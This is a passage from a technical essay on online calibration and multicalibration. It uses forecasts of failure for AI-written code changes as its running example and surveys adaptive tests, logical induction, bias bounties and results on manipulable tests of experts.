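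If the forecasts are correct, the chance that the average bias exceeds 0.061 on any of the $2^{100}$ reachable tests is less than 1%. An overseer who kept to 100 answers and found a bias of 0.1 would therefore have good evidence of a real error, but the same bias would mean little if the overseer had read every outcome before choosing the test.

An overseer can ask many more questions if most of the answers are "no". Suppose the overseer asks up to 1,000 questions of the form "is something wrong here?" and stops after the fifth "yes". There are about $8\times10^{12}$ possible sets of answers, and the rule gives 0.055, compared with 0.26 for 1,000 unrestricted answers. One of the methods of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues relies on this reduction in the number of possible answer sets.

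Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply the idea to leaderboards in prediction contests. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.1, the replies to 1,000 submissions can be encoded in about 184 bits.

At the other extreme, a single answer can reveal the whole record. The overseer could ask for a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weight 1/10 on the first round, 1/100 on the second, and so on. For the made-up record of ten code changes, the answer is 0.1100101, which lists all the outcomes up to the last failure. Liu, Qu and colleagues warn that with unrounded answers, the error can be unbounded as early as the second question. The number of possible answers therefore has to stay small.

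### Counting the tests and listing them

One can use the count without writing the tests down. Blum and Hardt's proof requires only that the entrant's next submission depends on earlier replies and that there are not too many possible replies.

The no-regret algorithm keeps a running total for every listed test, so $2^{100}$ tests would require about $10^{30}$ totals. The designer would also have to know, before play, what the investigator would ask after every possible answer and which test would follow. An investigator who works by hunch can't provide this information in advance.

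The number of reachable tests limits how badly *correct* forecasts can do on those tests, but it doesn't limit the bias of an algorithm that never received them. The earlier forecaster, which repeats the previous outcome, is wrong every time if the outcomes go 1, 0, 1, 0. Suppose an overseer checks whether its forecasts ran lower on odd rounds than on even ones, then writes a test for whichever rounds came out lower. Only two tests were reachable, so the rule gives 0.008, but the average bias is 0.5. The forecasts really were terrible, and the guarantee never covered odd and even rounds.

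### How rich a declared class may be

An overseer who wants to choose a test later can declare a very large class of tests before play. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues work out how large this class can be when tests may use the whole record and the current forecast. Their proof uses the minimax theorem to reduce the problem to one where the forecaster knows each outcome's probability, so any bias beyond rounding comes from chance. Two tests that are active in the same rounds of a run are then affected by the same chance variation, so they need to be counted only once.

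For example, take all the tests that are active only in round 10, and only if the first nine outcomes matched some particular pattern. There are 512 such tests, one for each pattern. But in any run, each of them is either never active or active in round 10 alone, so there are only two kinds of behaviour to count. A *sequential cover* is a set of templates in which, for every test and every possible run, some template matches the test throughout the run. Here two templates are enough. With $N$ now standing for the size of the cover, and with two possible outcomes, some forecaster keeps the chance that any test has an average bias above $\theta$ to at most

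$$8N\,e^{-T\theta^2/1024},$$

provided that $T$ is large enough. The constant is poor. For 1,000 templates and a 1% risk, a million rounds give $\theta=0.12$.

Foster and colleagues bound the size of the cover using the *Littlestone dimension*, which can be described as a guessing game. An opponent names a case, a guesser says whether the test gives it weight 1, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The opponent's declarations must always fit at least one test in the class. The dimension $L$ is the number of wrong guesses that the opponent can force. Over $T$ rounds, a cover needs at most $(eT)^L$ templates. When $T$ is 10,000, each unit of dimension multiplies this bound by about 27,000, which is roughly the number of possible sequences of 15 yes-or-no answers.

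Some very simple classes have an infinite dimension. Suppose every code change has a complexity score between 0 and 1, and the class contains every test of the form "weight 1 if the score is below $\theta$". The opponent can halve the interval where $\theta$ might lie without end, starting at 0.5. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) uses the same binary search to show that with finitely many possible scores, the dimension grows with the logarithm of their number. With 1,023 scores, it is 10.

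An adversary can use this search to recreate the fair-coin example inside a declared class. The outcomes are fair coin tosses, and the adversary picks only the scores. Every later score is higher than the current one after a failure and lower after a success. If the first five outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 is a failure, the scores could be 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125 and 0.78125. The three failures have scores below 0.8, and the two successes have scores above it. After 10,000 rounds, some threshold still separates the failures from the successes, and forecasts of 0.5 have a bias of about 2,500 on the test for scores below that threshold.

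Changing the forecasts doesn't help if the class also includes tests for scores above a threshold. One test's bias is then the sum of $1-p$ over all failures, and the other's is the sum of $-p$ over all successes. The expected gap between the two biases is $T/2$, so one must be at least $T/4$ in size. But the adversary needs scores with thousands of binary digits. With 1,023 possible scores, the strategy stops working after ten rounds.

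*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) studies a closely related problem, in which an adversary submits items one at a time and sees which ones a sampler keeps. For every set in some family, the share of items that fall in the set should be roughly the same in the final sample as in the full stream. The paper proves that a sample of fixed size can achieve this for streams of any length if and only if the family has finite Littlestone dimension. When items come independently from a fixed distribution, the weaker condition of finite VC dimension is enough, and thresholds satisfy it. The stronger condition is necessary here because the adversary can react to the sampler.

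Thresholds on the *forecast* are harmless even in the online game, because the forecaster chooses the forecasts and can keep them on a grid. Foster and colleagues prove their guarantee for any class of tests that use only the current forecast. With two possible outcomes, the worst average bias shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$, and the rate improves to roughly $T^{-1/2}$ if the class has finite VC dimension. They also allow the overseer to switch between such tests, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than $T$.

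Another way to declare a large class is to allow every test that a short program can compute. Foster and colleagues prove that some forecaster passes all programs of length $\ell$ that run for at most $U$ steps and look back at most $m$ rounds, provided $m\ell U$ grows more slowly than $T$. As a rough illustration, suppose the overseer fixes a programming language before play and may later write any test of up to 100 characters, at seven bits each. There are about $2^{700}$ such programs, so the $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ rule gives 0.22 over 10,000 rounds and 0.022 over a million. Foster and colleagues prove only that such a forecaster exists and don't give an efficient way to run it.

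### Forecasting without a list

An *oracle-efficient* forecaster calls a learning program to search the class of tests instead of going through them one by one. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such method for online multicalibration. The method turns the search for bias into a search for better predictions.

Take all the rounds with forecast $v$, and let $B$ be the bias on a test $f$ over those rounds. Changing the forecasts from $v$ to $v+\eta f(x)$ lowers their total squared error by

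$$2\eta B-\eta^2\sum f(x)^2 ,$$

which is largest at $\eta=B/\sum f(x)^2$, where it equals $B^2/\sum f(x)^2$. Suppose 500 AI-written changes got a forecast of 0.2 and 150 of them failed. The bias is 50, and raising those forecasts to 0.3 would lower the squared error by 2,500/500 = 5. Any bias therefore leaves room for improvement, and if nothing in the class can improve on $v$, there is no bias to find. (The class has to contain the adjusted predictions, as the class of linear functions does.)

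Garg and colleagues run one copy of an online regression program for each forecast value and send each round to only one of them. This works against an adaptive adversary even if the class of functions is infinite. For linear functions, the multicalibration error per round shrinks slowly, like $T^{-1/8}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.18 over a million rounds.

*Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) gives a forecasting method for a finite list of tests. Its error over $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 over a million rounds, but its computing time is proportional to the length of the list. To handle linear functions of $d$ features, the paper replaces the infinite class with a finite grid. The error then grows only like $\sqrt d$, but the running time grows like $(\sqrt T)^d$, which is $10^{20}$ steps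 for ten features and 10,000 rounds.

Their oracle-efficient version avoids the list and achieves $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 over a million rounds. It assumes that groups are yes-or-no sets, and that the contexts are either known in advance or can be told apart using a small set of groups. Its oracle must also find the worst combination of group and signs on past data, the same problem that Okoroafor shows can be intractable.

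These assumptions about contexts are hard to avoid when the oracle can only search past data. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that, in the fully adversarial setting, no learner with such an oracle can succeed in much less time than the square root of the number of options. For $2^{100}$ tests, that is about $10^{15}$ steps. Garg and colleagues avoid this limit by starting from a program that already learns online. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) also does this, using two copies of an online learner for each forecast value, one for each sign. According to Okoroafor, this method's error per round shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so the forecaster can match the rate for finite lists if it has a good enough online learner for the class. Farina and Perdomo's reduction achieves a faster rate, $T^{-1/2}$, by bounding the bias on each test directly instead of adding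 up errors at separate forecast values.

Searching without a list can also require more data. For independent samples, Okoroafor compares learners that can go through a list of the whole class with learners that can only call a search program. For a class of VC dimension 100 and a target error of 0.1, the rates give about 11,000 samples with a list and 100,000 without one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

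### Checking the new test on fresh rounds

If an overseer has written a test to fit the record, the simplest remedy is to freeze it and score it on rounds that were not used to write it. On those rounds it is a single fixed test, however many searches led to it. In the example with 100 irrelevant facts, the average bias would fall from 0.032 to around zero, give or take 0.005. The list of failed identifiers would match no new changes. If the forecaster that repeats the previous outcome faced the same alternating outcomes again, the test for odd rounds would still show a bias of 0.5.

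The fresh rounds show only whether the forecasts were biased on those rounds. If outcomes change over time, a real error in the old record may not appear again. Fresh data also don't extend the original guarantee to the new test, because the forecaster still isn't correcting for it. The designer would have to add the test to the list of tests the forecaster corrects for.

Once the overseer looks at the result and revises the test, the same rounds are no longer fresh. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) describes the obvious solution of splitting the data and using a separate piece for each question. With 10,000 fresh rounds and 100 versions of the test, each version gets 100 rounds, and the standard deviation due to chance rises from 0.005 to 0.05. If the overseer had written all 100 versions before looking, each could have used all 10,000 rounds, and the largest bias due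 to chance would typically have been about 0.014.

Reusing one fixed sample for questions that depend on earlier answers needs its own theory, because the analyst wants answers that are true of the stable population the sample came from. For 400 questions fixed in advance and 10,000 data points, the error is about 0.024, ignoring constants. Liu, Qu and colleagues explain that one round of adaptation can make the error grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ questions and $n$ data points, which is 0.2 in this example. Adding carefully chosen noise to each answer reduces it to about 0.045, because the noise hides details of the sample that later questions could exploit. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues showed that some methods can answer a number of adaptive questions nearly exponential in $n$, though these methods aren't computationally efficient. If the space of possible data is large enough,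 a lower bound in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) rules out accurate answers to many more than $n^2$ questions. None of these results carries over directly to online calibration, where there may be no stable population to learn about.

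## Can new tests be added while forecasting goes on?

A designer can add a test in any round, and the forecaster can correct for it from then on. But the earlier forecasts still count, so a late test starts with whatever bias they have already accumulated. The forecaster can keep that bias from growing much but can't guarantee that it will be removed.

### The debt of a late test

Suppose an overseer adds a test after round $s$, when the forecasts already have a bias of $B$ on it. The designer enters $B$ as the test's running total, and the forecaster corrects for it as usual. In the error-correction inequality that Perdomo and Recht use, the square of the bias grows by at most 1 per round, however large it already is. The sum can therefore start at round $s$ instead of round 1:

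$$|B_T|\ \le\ \sqrt{B^2+(T-s)} .$$

A test that joins after round 1,000 with a bias of 250 has an average bias of 0.25 per round. After round 11,000, its bias is at most $\sqrt{62{,}500+10{,}000}$, or about 269, so its average is at most about 0.024. The average falls to about a tenth of its old value only because the old errors are spread over eleven times as many rounds.

No forecaster could guarantee to bring the total bias below 250. If the test has weight 1 on every code change, and every change after round 1,000 fails, then outcome minus forecast is never negative after that round, so the total can't fall. Under the bound, the average bias reaches 0.01 only around round 30,300, while for a test listed from the start it does so by round 10,000.

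With a single test, the forecaster does slightly better than the bound, because a positive bias can only fall and so never exceeds 250. The square root matters when several tests share one forecaster. The sum of their squared totals then grows by at most the number of tests each round. If nine tests have been on the list for 1,000 rounds, their squared totals add up to at most 9,000. A tenth test that starts with a total of 250 adds 62,500, and the next 10,000 rounds add at most 100,000, so no total can exceed 414. Without the new test, the limit for the other nine would have been 315, so its starting total weakens their guarantee too.

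The designer could instead start the new test's total at zero, which lowers the limit for the old tests to 330. The new test's bias over the rounds after it is added is then also at most 330, but adding the 250 from earlier rounds means its overall bias could reach 580.

Starting the total at zero also often gives more useful forecasts. A forecaster that has only this test and starts with a total of +250 will forecast certain failure on every weighted round until the total reaches zero. If half of the changes fail, that takes about 500 rounds. The total is then near zero because forecasts that were too high have offset forecasts that were too low, and neither kind helped anyone decide which changes to review.

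### When new tests keep coming

Dilution fails if the overseer keeps adding tests with large debts. In the earlier example of fair-coin changes, the forecasts of 0.5 are correct. Suppose the overseer adds a test after rounds 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, each with weight 1 on every change that has failed so far and weight 0 on every later change. Each test starts with an average bias of about 0.25, purely by chance, which falls to about 0.125 by the time the next test is added. The worst average bias on the list therefore never falls much below 0.125, and ten such tests keep it there through the first million rounds. If the overseer adds a fitted test every round, the worst average stays near 0.25.

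Starting every new test at zero removes this problem, but the number of tests can still grow too fast. If one test is added per round, the sum of the squared totals in the simple method can grow by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, reaching about $T^2/2$ after $T$ rounds. That allows an average bias of 0.71, so the method guarantees almost nothing.

Exponential weights work much better with a growing list of tests because their bound depends on the logarithm of the number of tests. For 10,000 tests over 10,000 rounds, the $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ rule gives 0.03. The number of tests would have to double every round to make this bound useless. But the method divides its bet among all the tests before the first round, which is awkward when their number isn't known in advance.

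### Places for tests that nobody has written

The designer can reserve a share for every possible newcomer by numbering infinitely many places and giving each one a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The earlier proof needs just one change. The sum $W$ starts at 1, and the term for a test of prior weight $w$ is $w\,e^{\eta B}$. The expected bias on that test is then at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\eta}+\eta T,$$

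plus rounding error. A test of weight $w$ therefore costs $\ln(1/w)$, where a test on an equally weighted list costs $\ln(2N)$.

Lehrer's argument for countable sets of rules used weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These work over infinitely many rounds but shrink too quickly for a run of 10,000. The table compares them with weights of $1/(i(i+1))$ for place $i$, which also add up to 1. In both cases the test and its negative split the weight, and $\eta$ is 0.03.

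| Place on the list | Average bias allowed, weights $1/(i(i+1))$ | Average bias allowed, weights $1/2^i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.078 | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | no guarantee |

A list fixed at 1,000 tests has a bound of 0.055, so leaving the length open raises the bound for the thousandth test by about 40%.

The designer doesn't need to know what a place will hold. An empty place has weight 0 in every round, so its term in $W$ stays the same and the forecaster can ignore it. When an overseer invents a test in round 4,000, perhaps after studying the whole record, the test takes the next free place. The bound then covers the bias measured by that test from round 4,000 onward.

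In learning theory, a *sleeping expert* is an option that is inactive in some rounds. The standard method, described in *MetaCURL* (2024), treats an inactive expert as if it did whatever the learner does. The learner's regret against that expert therefore changes only in rounds when the expert is active, so an ordinary regret bound covers exactly those rounds.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes a learner that sets each new expert's weight when it enters. If $m$ experts enter together in the $j$-th of $J$ batches, the regret bound for each includes the term $\ln m+\ln j+\ln(1+\ln J)$. Suppose overseers add ten tests as experts every 100 rounds, for a total of 100 batches. The term is about 7.9 for a test in the fiftieth batch, compared with 6.9 for each test on a fixed list of 1,000. The learner's computing time per round is proportional to the number of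 experts that have entered so far.

All of these bounds guarantee little for a test that joins near the end. The term $\eta T$ counts every round of the game, including those before the test joined, so the bound for the test in thousandth place is 784 even if only 100 rounds remain. The bound from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* counts only a test's active rounds. Leaving out constants, it is about 58 over those 100 rounds, which is still an average of 0.58 per round.

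### What grows in the 2026 algorithms

Two recent algorithms add new tests while forecasting goes on, though not new groups. In the May 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, the forecaster starts with one interval, from 0 to 1, and a single forecast value, its midpoint 0.5. Whenever it has used an interval's midpoint often enough, it splits that interval in half. With 1,000 groups and 10,000 rounds, the first split comes after 18 rounds. An interval of length 1/2 splits after its midpoint has been used about 69 times, and one of length 1/4 after about 274. The algorithm waits this long because a finer grid helps only once rounding errors outweigh the effects of chance.

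Every new interval needs two new tests for each group, one for forecasts that are too high and one for forecasts that are too low. The algorithm treats these tests as sleeping experts and keeps a separate copy of each for every possible starting round, which lets it limit the bias over any unbroken stretch of rounds while an interval is active. An overseer could use the same method to check how the forecasts have done since a particular software release. For a given test, 10,000 starting rounds would add about 9 to the logarithm in the bound.

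The possible intervals are known in advance, but the new forecasts in the October 2026 algorithm of Huang and colleagues are not, because they are averages of outcomes seen during play. A good candidate may turn up only after the rounds in which it would have helped. The algorithm therefore averages over blocks of different lengths, with four short blocks making up each longer one. It gets rough candidates early from the short blocks and precise ones later from the long blocks. It stores a new candidate only if it is far enough from those already stored at that level of precision. This spacing limits how many candidates can ever be added, so the list can't keep growing as it did in the examples above.

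Other work discusses group families that "grow", but in a different sense. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* notes that a $T^{2/3}$ error rate is possible for any family whose size is at most a fixed power of $T$. A designer planning a longer game can therefore list more groups, but the list is still written before the game starts.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use a list of every betting strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out. They want to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Each probability is the price of a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process publishes more theorems each day.

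The testers are *traders*. On day $n$, a trader sees all prices through that day and decides how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. Its profit on a statement is the outcome minus the price, multiplied by the number of shares, so the number of shares serves as the test's weight. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, for the same reason that Skeptic's stake had to be continuous in defensive forecasting. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

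A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was published, gain 50 cents every day. Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

To construct such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues number all the efficiently computable traders and add them to the market one at a time:

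1. Trader $k$ sleeps until day $k$.
2. From then on, the algorithm runs a copy of it for each budget of $b$ = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and stops each copy from losing more than its budget.
3. It gives each copy a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ and adds all their orders together to make one large trader.
4. It searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

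Over all days, the large trader gains less than \$1. The budgets limit the other copies' weighted losses to at most \$2 in total. A single copy can therefore contribute at most \$3, so its own profit is at most $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. This bound is finite for every trader, so none of them can exploit the market.

If an overseer thinks of a new strategy on day 5,000 and a fast program can carry it out, that program already has a number on this list. But the number may be large, and the cap on a trader's profit grows quickly with its number. Trader 10 with a budget of \$1 has a cap of \$6,144. If it gains at most a dollar a day, prices could be badly wrong in ways it profits from for nearly 17 years without breaking the bound. For trader 100, the cap is about $7.6\times10^{30}$ dollars. Exponential weights give a far better bound with the same priors. Their sum contains $e^{\eta B}$, so a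 low weight $w$ affects the bound on $B$ only through its logarithm, whereas here the cap on profit grows like $1/w$.

The criterion implies that each statement's price converges and that the limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities. It also implies that if the average bias converges on statements selected by a fast rule, which may depend continuously on the prices, it converges to zero.

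The average bias need not converge to zero, however. Suppose the statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute in time, so 50 cents is a sensible price for each one. At the end of each cluster, that cluster makes up about 90% of the statements so far, so the average bias is at least 0.4 in size, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The theorem guarantees only that the average repeatedly comes close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove convergence to zero for rules that leave enough time between the chosen statements for a fast program to learn how the earlier ones turned out.

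The method also works for outcomes that depend on the forecast. For example, a statement can say, in effect, "my price on day $n$ is below 50 cents". Its truth depends on the price by the same rule that the adversary uses to defeat deterministic forecasters. For a sequence of such statements, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents. Traders can't profit from the tiny differences that remain, because their orders can't change abruptly at 50 cents.

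None of this establishes when the prices will be good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any provable statement and any level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, and calculate a day after which the statement's price will stay above that level. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day after the calculated one on which the price was still too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below a dollar. But deciding provability is known to be impossible for theories rich enough to describe computer programs. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

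### Bias bounties

Software companies pay outsiders to find security holes, and some have offered similar rewards for finding bias in AI models. Twitter held a week-long contest in 2021 to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and people judged the written entries. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings.

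Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a scheme that repairs the model automatically. Nobody has to list the groups in advance. A participant submits a group $g$ on which the current model $f$ does badly, together with a model $h$ that does better there. If the claim checks out, the new model is

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } g,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

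Requiring a better model shows that improvement is possible. A high error rate alone might just mean that the cases are hard.

Suppose AI-written changes to payment code make up 5% of all changes, and the submitted model lowers the average loss (a measure of error between 0 and 1) on them from 0.30 to 0.10. Predictions for all other changes stay the same, so the overall loss falls by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If every accepted submission lowers the overall loss by at least $\varepsilon$, at most $\ell_0/\varepsilon$ submissions can be accepted, where $\ell_0$ is the starting loss. With a starting loss of 0.2 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 20. A company that pays in proportion to the improvement also knows the maximum it could pay in total.

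The same argument works for forecasts because removing a bias lowers their squared error, as Roth shows in the draft textbook *Uncertain*. If the forecasts for the payment changes ran 20 percentage points too low, correcting them would lower the overall squared error by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. At most 500 corrections of that size are possible, because squared error starts at no more than 1.

When groups overlap, a new patch can worsen predictions for a group that an earlier patch repaired. For example, a model that does better on large changes overall may do worse on large changes to payment code. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore also give a version of the update that keeps the loss on previously repaired groups from rising, apart from small estimation errors.

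The scheme needs fresh data to check submissions, since some participants will find groups on which the model looks bad only by chance. The organizer tests each submission on a holdout set that participants can't see and tells them only whether it passed. The threshold is a measured improvement of $\tfrac34\varepsilon$. With enough data, every accepted submission then has a true improvement of at least $\varepsilon/2$, and no rejected one has more than $\varepsilon$. For $U$ submissions and a chance $\delta$ of any error, the required number of cases is

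$$n\ \ge\ \frac{65\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3} .$$

With 1,000 submissions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 1% chance of error, the requirement is about 793,000 cases. A million submissions would require only about 1.24 million cases, because nearly all the answers are "no". Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 has a much larger effect, multiplying the requirement by a thousand.

The holdout set also has to represent the cases the model will be used on. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that their scheme can't detect problems caused by a badly sampled group or missing information. If many people search a group and its error stays high, the organizer may need to collect better data on it.

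The limit on the number of patches holds only if outcomes don't react to the model. Say the model forecasts a 0.2 chance of failure for AI-written changes, but 40% of the changes fail. A participant reports this, and a patch raises the forecast to 0.4. Reviewers then check these changes more carefully, and the failure rate drops to 20%. The next participant correctly reports that the forecast is too high, so another patch lowers it to 0.2, the reviewers relax, and 40% fail again. Each patch is right for the data that justified it, but the patching never ends.

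An online forecaster doesn't need stable outcomes, so a designer could use the bounty only to find groups and give each accepted group the next free place on the forecaster's list. In this example, the forecaster could pass the new test by alternating between 20% and 40%. Its forecasts would average 30%, matching the average failure rate, but each would still be off by 20 percentage points.

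## What does passing or failing show about the forecaster?

Passing a test that the forecaster knew in advance shows that the record has the property tested. It doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about the cases, because an algorithm can pass without any such knowledge. Failing can be good evidence that the forecasts were wrong, if the tester chose each weight before seeing the outcome it applied to.

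An ignorant forecaster can pass the test. Computer scientists mostly take this as assurance that anyone can produce forecasts that are safe to use, while economists mostly take it as a warning that tests can't tell experts from impostors. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, describe both views and say that the choice between them depends on what one wants from the forecasts.

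### The case for using the forecasts

Suppose a company can keep an engineer on standby while a code change goes live. Standby costs 1 unit and makes a failure harmless, while a failure without standby costs 10. If the forecasts were true probabilities, the company should skip standby whenever the forecast is below 0.1.

Now take the AI-written changes with forecasts below 0.1, and let $B$ be the bias on the test that gives weight 1 to exactly those rounds. If the company had paid for standby on all of them, it would have saved

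$$\sum(10y_t-1)=\sum(10p_t-1)+10B\ \le\ 10B,$$

because each $p_t$ is below 0.1. If the bias is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, the company could have saved at most 1,000 units, or 0.1 per round. A similar calculation covers the changes that did get standby. The company therefore loses little by treating the forecasts as true probabilities, and the algebra never asks where they came from.

According to Vovk and colleagues, once any law of probability, such as the law of large numbers, is expressed as a continuous betting strategy, there is an algorithm whose forecasts obey that law whatever the outcomes are.

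Olszewski and Sandroni point out, however, that forecasts made to pass a test can stay far from the true probabilities and may lack every property the test doesn't check. The company in the example has no assurance about payment code unless the designer listed a test for it.

### The case against trusting the forecaster

Suppose instead that the company is hiring an outside expert and wants to know whether the expert has information that it lacks. It offers a contract that pays 10 units up front and fines the expert 100 if the forecasts later fail an agreed test. The test fails correct forecasts at most 1% of the time, so an informed expert expects to gain at least 9 units and signs the contract.

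An ignorant expert doesn't know the odds of anything. Olszewski and Sandroni assume this expert is as cautious as possible and judges the contract by its worst average payoff over all sequences of outcomes. But if some random strategy passes with probability 98% on every sequence, the worst average is 10 − 2 = 8, so the ignorant expert signs too. The company can then predict the test result before seeing any outcomes, and it has paid for forecasts it could have generated itself.

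*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* objects that this literature doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. In the standby example, the company benefits from the forecasts whether or not the expert is informed. The difference matters when the company wants to rely on the expert for something no test covered, such as a decision about payment code.

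### Which tests can an ignorant forecaster pass?

Economists use "test" for any rule that returns a verdict of pass or fail. To avoid confusion with tests that give weights to rounds, call such a rule an *exam*. One exam might fail a forecaster if the average bias on any listed test exceeds 0.05. Two definitions matter:

- An exam *accepts the truth* with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with at least that probability, whatever process generates the outcomes.
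- An exam is *manipulable* with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if some random forecasting strategy passes with at least that probability on every sequence of outcomes. The strategy may depend on the exam.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives a simple example of manipulation. The test compares the forecaster with a benchmark, such as a fair coin, and the forecaster passes if the forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Over ten rounds there are 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, give it probability zero, and give each of the others probability 1/1,023. This is more than the coin's 1/1,024, so the forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs.

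The forecasts nearly match the coin's probabilities. The first gives probability 0.4995 to the excluded sequence's opening outcome, and once the outcomes depart from that sequence, every later forecast is 0.5. An honest expert who knew that the coin was fair would forecast 0.5 every time and fail, because a tie doesn't count as a pass.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proves that the problem extends to every test that ends by a fixed date, uses only the recorded forecasts and outcomes, and is very likely to pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities can still pass with high probability on every sequence by randomizing its forecasts. The proof uses the minimax theorem again, with the chance of passing in place of the expected gain. If the forecaster knew the true probabilities, it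 could announce them and pass with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The theorem then implies that some randomized strategy does almost as well without knowing them.

The exam can be of any kind, not just a test of bias or calibration, and making it harder doesn't help if it still accepts the truth. However, the proof doesn't give a practical way to find the strategy. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, stress that these results show only that such strategies exist.

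Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, allow the exam to use more information. Before the first outcome, the forecaster hands over a *theory*, which gives a forecast after every possible history. The exam may fail the theory on any date, with no deadline. It is *future-independent* if the decision to fail a theory on some date uses only the outcomes so far and the theory's forecasts up to that date, including forecasts for histories that didn't happen. Such an exam can't fail a theory today for forecasting that if tomorrow's change fails, the next one will fail too.

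Every future-independent exam that accepts the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$ is manipulable with probability arbitrarily close to $1-\varepsilon$. An exam is future-independent if it uses only an ordinary record and any failure comes at a finite date, since the record at that date contains no later forecasts. Asking for forecasts a fixed number of rounds ahead doesn't change the result.

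Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, drops the requirement that failure must come at a finite date. The test may depend on the whole infinite record, as it must when checking whether an average converges to zero. It only has to be a *Borel* function, which roughly means that the set of passing records can be built from events settled in finite time by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Any test someone would write down in practice has this property. Shmaya's proof also allows outcomes to depend on earlier forecasts, so it covers an adaptive adversary.

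| Result | What the exam may read | When it may fail a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | the forecasts and outcomes on record | by a fixed date |
| Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) | also forecasts for histories that didn't happen, up to the date of failure | at any finite date |
| Shmaya | the forecasts and outcomes on record | after the whole infinite record |

All three results require the forecaster to know the test. Choosing the test at random doesn't help the tester if the forecaster knows the probabilities used to choose it. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove that no single random strategy can guarantee a positive chance of passing every future-independent test that accepts the truth with probability one half.

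### Exams that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, found the first test that accepts the truth and isn't manipulable. For each theory, the set of passing sequences has probability 1 under that theory but is small in a topological sense. One example of such a set is the sequences with a long-run failure rate of one half. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1, but after any finite opening, later outcomes can still move the failure rate away from one half.

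Any random strategy an ignorant forecaster uses fails with probability 1 on uncountably many sequences. But the proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. As a result, nobody can work out whether the forecaster passes even in simple cases, such as forecasts of 0.5 when every third outcome is 0 and the rest are 1.

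Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 paper removes this assumption with an explicit exam:

1. The tester numbers a collection of sequences that includes a continuation of every possible opening, such as all sequences with finitely many failures.
2. For each sequence $i$ and each whole number $k$, the tester finds a cutoff round. It is the earliest round by which the theory gives a probability of at most $2^{-(k+i)}$ to outcomes that match sequence $i$ so far but depart from it later.
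3. The theory fails if the actual sequence isn't in the collection and, for every $k$, matches some sequence $i$ up to its cutoff.

The probabilities in step 2 add up to $2^{-k}$, so a correct theory has at most that chance of failing. This holds for every $k$, so the chance is zero. An ignorant forecaster may draw a theory at random, but nature can follow one of the numbered sequences past the cutoffs of nearly all the theories that might have been drawn, then switch to another sequence and follow it past its cutoffs, and so on.

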